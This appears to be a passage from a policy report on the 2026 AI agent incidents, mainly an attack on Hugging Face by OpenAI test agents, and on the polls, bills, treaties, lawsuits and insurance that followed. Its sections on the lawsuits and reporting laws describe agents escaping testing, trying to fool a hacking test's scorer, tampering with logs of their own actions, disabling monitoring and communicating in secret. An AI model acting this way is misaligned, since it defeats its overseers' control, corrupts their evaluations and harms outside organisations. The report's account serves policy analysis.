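Harm across borders is the easiest condition for AI agents to meet. The German wiki met it, though the harm was trivial, but a more serious accident might not. If an agent crashed hospital systems in one country, other governments would probably treat the deaths as that country's problem, much as they treated Three Mile Island as an American one. A faulty model that made the same wrong payments in forty countries would give all their governments a reason to negotiate, but harm spread that widely is less likely to upset voters in any one country. The accident most likely to produce a national law is therefore a poor candidate for producing a treaty.

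AI has only some of the international institutions that could help produce a treaty. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes as giving every country a voice. The panel could do for AI what expert reviews did for ozone. But neither body has the IAEA's decades of technical work or its experience sending inspectors, and AI has nothing like the nuclear guidelines that the United States and the Soviet Union had helped write before they needed them.

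American and Chinese interests overlap on only a few points. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The published wording doesn't define an incident. The two governments also use different names for the technology. The American text refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline also required little of either rival and limited neither side's weapons, but the two governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests a few weeks later.

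The industry is divided too. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A company that could sell safer agents than its rivals might support strict rules for the same reason DuPont did, but it would also want the rules to suit its own product. Hibbs describes how reactor makers, whose designs contained a meltdown in different ways, urged their governments to ensure that no new standard favoured a competitor.

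Whether a solution is available depends on what governments want to do. A duty to report incidents would be fairly easy to write, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A binding limit on dangerous agents would be much harder, because governments have no agreed way of measuring how likely an agent is to break into someone else's server, whereas inspectors can count tonnes of CFCs. Governments could measure the computing power used to train a model, but the attack on Hugging Face also depended on the task, the agents' budgets and the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off.

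### Whose agent was it?

Attribution is the hardest condition to meet when AI agents cause the harm. Fallout from Chernobyl contained substances that pointed to a reactor, and the wind showed roughly where it had come from, so Sweden didn't need Soviet help to trace it. The commands an agent leaves in its victim's logs may look much the same whichever model wrote them. The companies that built and ran the agent usually hold the records that would identify it, which is why Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to learn whose agents had attacked it.

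In that case, one company had both built and run the model, and it cooperated once it found out. Suppose instead that a Brazilian research firm runs an agent on a rented server in Ireland, and the agent crashes a Portuguese hospital's records system while looking up waiting times for a client in Canada. The model came from a Chinese developer that lets anyone download it, and the research firm had removed some of the model's safeguards.

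The developer can say that the firm removed the safeguards, and the firm can say that the model ignored an instruction to use only public websites. Both may be telling the truth, and the client asked a harmless question. The developer has no logs to check, because the model never ran on its computers. The facts might take months to establish even if all the governments helped, and some would be protecting their own companies.

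The 1986 treaty mostly avoids this problem, because a reactor stays in one place and the government there has to report the accident. Negotiators of an equivalent treaty for agents would have to decide whether Brazil, Ireland, China or Canada must report. Brazil is probably the best choice, because the firm there holds the agent's credentials, has the most useful records and can switch the agent off. The developer's country would be a better choice if the same fault appeared in many firms' agents at once, since no single firm would see the pattern.

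An early-warning treaty would not have to settle who was to blame. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union agreed to report future nuclear accidents but refused to pay compensation for the damage abroad. A duty to warn is therefore much easier to agree on than an international compensation system, which would have to divide the blame among the developer, the firm and the client.

Even if a treaty had required governments to warn each other about AI incidents in July 2026, the American government would have had nothing to report during the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. This duty would be much more useful if national laws first required companies to monitor their agents.

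## How the public and governments responded to the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so they are a good test of whether damage on that scale can change policy. By 5 December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills, but none had become law. The White House had taken its own steps, six countries had signed a voluntary declaration in Paris, and large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted stricter rules. But large majorities had wanted them before July too, and people also had other worries about AI that autumn.

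### What Americans told pollsters

The poll that asked most directly about agents was Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even after a summer of stories about agents breaking into other people's computers, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing the harm.

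The same poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. Most people will agree to a safety rule if the question leaves out its drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, which makes the 86% more convincing. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down.

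The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly", by 76% to 54%. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither.

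Other polls that autumn had similar results. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll covered in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) on 2 October, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan" probably increased support. By late October, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

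Polls from 2026 do not show that fear of human extinction from AI rose over the summer, although the reported figures nearly tripled. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In mid-September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the figure in its title, and two weeks later Quinnipiac reported 73%. But the June survey asked whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about a possible threat, and people can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen.

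### How much opinion moved

Quinnipiac has now asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, which makes it possible to measure changes in opinion. The earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

| Date of release | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

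The 11-point rise came before the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, the figure fell by two points, which is well within the polls' margin of error. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin on the difference between the two is about 4.7 points (3.3 multiplied by the square root of two), so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three.

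That rules out a large jump in this answer, but the question doesn't measure alarm about rogue agents very well. Someone could read about the attack, decide that AI might be catastrophic one day, and still expect it to keep helping with emails in the meantime.

Answers to questions about serious risks may have changed more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The large rise among liberals could have happened at any point in those three years.

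Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% the following August. It then stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey up to late June 2026. ChatGPT and the publicity around it seem to have worried people more than the three years of incidents since. A reading well above 52% in Pew's next survey would be the first good evidence that the events of summer 2026 had a similar effect.

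Democrats and Republicans have also switched places on confidence in AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence was still 46%, so the national figure doesn't show the change within each party. The 2026 survey ran from 5 July to 1 August, so some people answered before the attack and others after OpenAI had admitted responsibility. The reversal may have more to do with who is president than with anything agents did. It hasn't yet extended to views on rules for AI, since 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

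A better test would be to survey the same people before and after OpenAI's announcement, which avoids the noise that comes from drawing a new sample each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. According to its method notes, 1,241 of them answered again in a second round that ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before the announcement. A third round with the same people would show who changed their minds.

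Public support for AI rules had little room to grow because it was already high before the break-in became known. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, was published on 13 July, three days before the public learned of the break-in. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% supported a federal power to block a risky one. In June, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute's question described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which makes them hard to oppose. But Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a similar result from a Fox News poll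 the previous December that included the best argument for moving fast, which was staying ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters still chose careful development, and two in ten chose moving fast.

The public already wanted regulation before the attack, but the attack may have changed how much people care about it. In Jain's June survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and most of those who thought extinction likely did not name it either. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that 86% of people hold if hardly any of them will vote on it. In late September, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), but those voters could still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as the price of petrol. Asking voters about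 their top issues again would be a better measure of the attack's political effect than another poll on whether they want safety.

### Washington before and after July

The US government had begun tightening its oversight of the most advanced models before any agent reached Hugging Face in July. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that modestly increased this oversight. Anthropic also temporarily withdrew its Fable 5 model from the market that month under government pressure.

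An open letter on the speed of AI development, titled *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Congress, which normally takes a break in August, was still quiet in early September. By the middle of that month, after news broke about the German wiki and a dozen more affected websites, a draft bill had appeared in the Senate and a coalition had published its own letter. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams.

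This sequence fits the idea that policy windows open as experience of a problem builds up. The attack on a company that few voters had heard of first led to a letter, and draft legislation followed after a cover-up allegation and a growing list of victims. But the congressional calendar may also explain the timing, because Congress would have been busier in mid-September than in August whatever OpenAI's agents had done.

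Company leaders also asked for rules. By October, some of the people building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, Fortune reports. President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

### Three bills that are not yet law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

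The proposals in Congress differ considerably in what they would require of companies. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it includes a clause on developers' liability. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

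Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the July attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The model did its damage during a test, when a developer would still be gathering evidence to support its application. A government evaluator working inside OpenAI could in principle have noticed the message boards in May or June. To prevent the attack, though, the evaluator would have needed to have the authority to stop a test and to be more suspicious than OpenAI's own staff, who noticed some of the boards but did not see what they meant.

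The features the three bills share may matter more. Past rules came fastest where an agency already had the legal power to act, and the United States has no such agency for AI. Even a weak law that created one would let the government respond to the next accident in weeks instead of waiting for Congress.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills soon. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The bills will also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress passed its first steamboat law in 1838, 73 days after the Moselle exploded, but by 5 December 2026, 137 days after OpenAI's announcement, it had passed none of these bills.

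The White House has its own body, the SI Force, named after the administration's term for advanced AI. Its work on outside auditors is due by 31 December. These auditors could be more independent than the investigators of the July attack, who needed OpenAI's invitation, but only if companies can't refuse them entry or cut their findings before publication. An initiative like this is quicker to start than a law, but a president can also drop it without anyone else's approval.

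### Declarations abroad

Other governments mostly issued statements. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts would not have helped during the July attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

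On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The timetable is ambitious because independent oversight would mean governments letting outsiders examine their most valuable companies. The talks are likely to resemble the slow negotiations over the pandemic agreement more than the quick ones after Chernobyl.

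A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office set out a plan for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The G20's advantage over the gathering in Paris is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country could block any provision it disliked. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter.

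British public opinion may have encouraged this. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September, after a week of public warnings about the technology. But the prime minister has chosen the slower route by making a domestic law wait for a treaty.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Older than the July attack? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's incident-reporting duties | Law | Yes |
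| California's SB 53 | State law | Yes |
| Executive order of 2 June | Presidential order | Yes |
| SI Force | White House initiative | No |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed bills | No, in their current form |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No |
| Paris Call | Voluntary declaration | No |
| UN framework | A request, with a one-year target | No |
| Manchester Compact | A plan for 2027 | No |

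Every binding measure in the table is older than the attack.

### Did reporting laws bring the incidents to light?

Europe and California already had laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. As far as the public record shows, those laws played no part in bringing the events of 2026 to light. The two companies announced the July attack themselves, and reporters and independent researchers exposed the activity on other websites. OpenAI disclosed the leaked images in September, after those reporters and researchers had been investigating the company for three weeks.

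Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days of discovering them. The law's short list of such incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in July, so none of these categories applied.

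The remaining item covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer of a hacking test and interfered with records of their own actions. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is a "control" and how much the risk had grown. Reports go to a state emergency office and the law exempts them from public-records requests, so even if the incident clearly qualified, OpenAI could have reported it in July without the public knowing.

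The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The weekend intrusion at Hugging Face, which led the company to rebuild some machines, does not clearly meet any of these criteria. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, such as the model behind most of the attack. This exclusion does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest of the agents, because it was already on the market.

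A voluntary code that accompanies the Act comes closer. It asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, and OpenAI has signed it. The leaked ChatGPT images may fall under a different law, Europe's data protection regulation, which gives companies 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to the authorities. OpenAI could argue that the images were no longer personal data because its filter was meant to separate each image from its owner, but that argument would be weak for images that show a recognisable face.

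All these duties apply only when there is harm, but the 2026 incidents were mostly near misses. A law could instead have required a report whenever agents communicated or reached the internet in ways their developer had not allowed. This would have made little difference to the news of the attack itself, since OpenAI went public one day after it found the Hugging Face credentials. But it could have helped by requiring OpenAI to report an earlier warning sign, a previous message board that its staff had come across on 27 June. Under California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. Under a 72-hour limit, like the one in a New York law due to take effect in January 2027, it would have been due on 30 June, a week before the tests resumed.

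A reporting duty only works if somebody recognises the event as reportable, which OpenAI's staff might not have done in June. A broad duty would also produce many reports of trivial events. Reports alone are not enough either, as the midair collision near Washington in January 2025 showed. Still, a regulator with a hundred minor reports could at least have asked OpenAI why its agents kept building message boards.

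### Jobs, data centres and the midterm elections

The attack competed for attention with other worries about AI, some of which reach far more people. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points between the same two Quinnipiac polls, so fear for jobs is a likelier explanation for that rise than anything an agent did. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) also linked job fears to doubts about government. In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and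 the doubters were especially likely to think AI would reduce the number of jobs.

Data centres are a more local grievance. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 65% of adults opposed one in their community, and most of the opponents cited electricity costs or water use. By October, about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the United States, and data centres had become a prominent issue in several of the autumn's election campaigns. A voter angry about an electricity bill may well tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without having the attack on Hugging Face in mind.

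Fear of hackers using AI is harder to separate from fear of rogue agents, because the July attack is evidence of both dangers. Finance ministers who rehearse for an AI attack on their banks are mainly thinking of criminals and hostile states. They would have had reason to rehearse even without the July attack, since criminals had already been using agents in serious attacks for months.

Insiders helped make the incidents public. If employees had not talked about the wiki, OpenAI might have kept that episode to itself for longer, and September's debate would have had only one large incident to discuss. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. The dispute kept OpenAI's conduct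 in the news for reasons largely unrelated to its agents' capabilities.

The November midterm elections probably had the largest effect on what Congress can do next. In late September, Democrats led Republicans 51% to 39% in voting intentions for the House of Representatives, and Quinnipiac University Poll found that independents sided with the Democrats on AI as well as on the economy. The Democrats went on to win. Members of Congress tend to publish bills on popular subjects in an election year, so the three bills published in a few months are weaker evidence of the attack's influence than they seem.

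The content of the bills is better evidence of what motivated Congress than their timing. The bills would place evaluators inside AI companies, which addresses failures that occur before a product reaches the public, as happened in July. A Congress worried only about jobs would have written rules on layoffs or retraining, and one worried about electricity would have targeted data centres. But some of these proposals predate the attack. The AI Policy Institute's June survey already asked about mandatory standards to stop AI evading human control, and voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. The attack probably gave people who already wanted such rules a real example to cite, and showed them that the rules had to cover models before release.

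## Who pays: lawsuits, liability and insurance

Courts can respond to a rogue agent without new laws from Congress. By December 2026, California and a nonprofit had each sued OpenAI over the July attack, and campaigners had asked a judge to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. The cases rely mostly on general laws much older than AI agents. These laws work well for some victims, but a small firm whose own agent deletes its records could win its case and still recover very little.

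### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

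Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the places the agents reached. Some agents got into employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. That count doesn't show how serious the typical incident was, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents in detail. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

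The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices as well as unlawful and unfair ones. OpenAI had assured the public that it watched its models closely during testing. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for. This looks like the stronger claim, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the July tests.

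The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as a clean river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint, after almost two decades of litigation. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public, and that the danger has passed. Bonta's best answer to the first argument is that the list of organisations harmed is long. To the second, he can answer that OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October.

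Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state is asking for the return of money that people and organisations lost, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack counted, they would total about $88 million. Judges have a lot of freedom in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing communications.

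A court order could matter more than damages. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests and to stop any test in which agents start communicating in secret. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and it might come years after the attack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its technical report and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint about being singled out may be fair as a point about politics, but it is a risky legal defence, because if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it. A company also isn't excused because its competitors are equally careless. In a famous 1932 case, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for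 not carrying radios even though most of the industry didn't carry them either.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. Boone notes that Bonta cites its early October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that publishes less would give a prosecutor less to quote, so lawsuits can discourage the openness that everyone else needs to learn from near misses, unless the law also punishes companies for hiding them.

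### Two suits by campaigners

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone to access them. OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because California has barred that defense since 1 January 2026 for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

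The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle for LASST. OpenAI's staff had seen one of the message boards in June, but they didn't find the Hugging Face credentials until 20 July, after the break-in was over. LASST argues that the company already knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A court would have to decide whether knowing that agents were misbehaving counts as knowing that they were breaking into someone else's computers. LASST must also explain how it was harmed, because the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

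On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits argue that the companies are engaging in unfair business practices, and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

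A judge is unlikely to grant that. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that the practice cost them money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can count the staff time it spends countering a practice, so Public Citizen may meet this requirement. It would then have to persuade one trial judge to halt an industry that California's legislature chose to regulate through SB 53 rather than ban. The executives' warnings are awkward for the companies, but a warning that something might end in catastrophe falls well short of proving that building it is unlawful. If the suit survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, it could still force them to hand over internal documents.

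### A small firm tries to get its money back

Most victims of agents will be less well known than Hugging Face. Suppose a landscaping firm with eight employees pays a start-up $200 a month for an agent that manages its bookings and invoices. The start-up built the agent on a large AI company's model. The owner asks the agent to clear out old appointments, and it deletes the customer list, the unpaid invoices and the only backup. The firm loses $180,000, mostly because it can no longer prove what its customers owe.

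To win a negligence case, the firm must first show that somebody owed it a duty of care. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care", according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2026 law on the autonomy defence. The start-up is the obvious defendant because it sold the agent for this job. The model's developer never dealt with the firm and can argue that it could not have known what the start-up would connect the model to.

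The firm can now establish foreseeability fairly easily. It has to show only that this general kind of harm was predictable, and agents had already deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS. Each publicised deletion makes foreseeability easier to prove in later cases.

Causation is harder to prove. The start-up can blame the model for misreading a simple request. The developer can blame the start-up for letting the agent delete records without asking, and both can blame the firm for keeping only one backup, in a place the agent could reach. The ban on the autonomy defence allows these arguments, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It also applies to people who use AI, so if the landscaper's agent had wiped a customer's files,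 the landscaper couldn't blame the agent either.

The landscaper's claim is also weaker because nobody was hurt and nothing physical broke. Courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, partly because one accident can cost thousands of people money. When a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood in 2015, local businesses sued for their lost trade, and in 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled against them. The landscaper could argue that its records were property and that the agent destroyed them, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

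A judge may therefore tell the firm to rely on its contract with the start-up. Software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to a year's fees, which here would be $2,400, or a little over 1% of the loss. Big customers face such limits too. Delta put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta go ahead with a claim of gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap. A landscaper probably can't afford to litigate such a claim for years, as an airline can.

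The firm's strongest claim may rest on the start-up's advertising. If the website promised that the agent would never delete anything without asking, the firm can sue for misrepresentation, and California courts won't let a contract shield a company from liability for its own fraud. But the firm would have to prove that the start-up knew the promise was false or made it carelessly, and if the start-up was only careless, the cap might still apply. In July 2026 a California business owner brought a similar claim, alleging that OpenAI had misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT's legal advice was, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026).

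Suppose the landscaper wins anyway, but the court finds the landscaper 25% at fault for having only a single backup. The award is $135,000. If the same failure hit 40 customers and the start-up has $500,000 left, each of them gets $12,500 before legal fees. This is a general weakness of liability law. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of being sued for more than that can't make it any more careful.

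A patient injured because an agent crashed a hospital's records system would avoid several of these obstacles, because the injury is physical and the patient never agreed to limit anyone's liability. The main dispute would be over causation. By contrast, people whose agents overpay their bills by $60 a year will hardly ever sue on their own, and many consumer contracts prohibit them from suing as a group.

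### The FTC and a draft federal clause

The landscaper could complain to the Federal Trade Commission. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents are independent actors and wants to deal with them under the agency's existing powers. Brinsa reports that Ferguson also suggested the FTC could pursue AI developers that hide incidents, as it does companies that fail to disclose data breaches. Lawsuits discourage developers from being open about incidents, and this would partly offset that by making silence legally risky too.

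Ferguson's position is easier on developers than it first sounds. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought a company should be liable for a customer's misuse of a product with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer was planning. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. By that logic the start-up would be liable if it had lied about deletions, while the model's developer might not be. Ferguson's remarks are not law, and the FTC can do little to recover the landscaper's money, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main method of getting money back for victims.

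Congress could settle some of these arguments. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's comparison of the bills. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, or the hospital patient, by making it clear that the developer is liable. How much it helped them would depend on whether they still had to prove carelessness. The landscaper might get nothing from it, since a firm harmed by its own agent is a customer and may not count as a third party.

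### What insurers have done

Insurance could pay the landscaper without a lawsuit, if the policy covers what happened. General liability insurance pays for harm a firm does to others, and standard American wording doesn't treat electronic data as property. A cyber policy is more promising, but some cover only attacks, and this wasn't one because the landscaper's own agent used a valid login.

In 2025, insurers began writing exclusions for claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which it called "absolute", for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It would remove cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November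 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

Other insurers have chosen to sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla began selling AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's underwriters in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched that July. In 2026 the broker Lockton Re was still warning of widening gaps in cover, and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had not yet caught up.

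The exclusions make sense because AI failures can be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from one AI provider's mistake.

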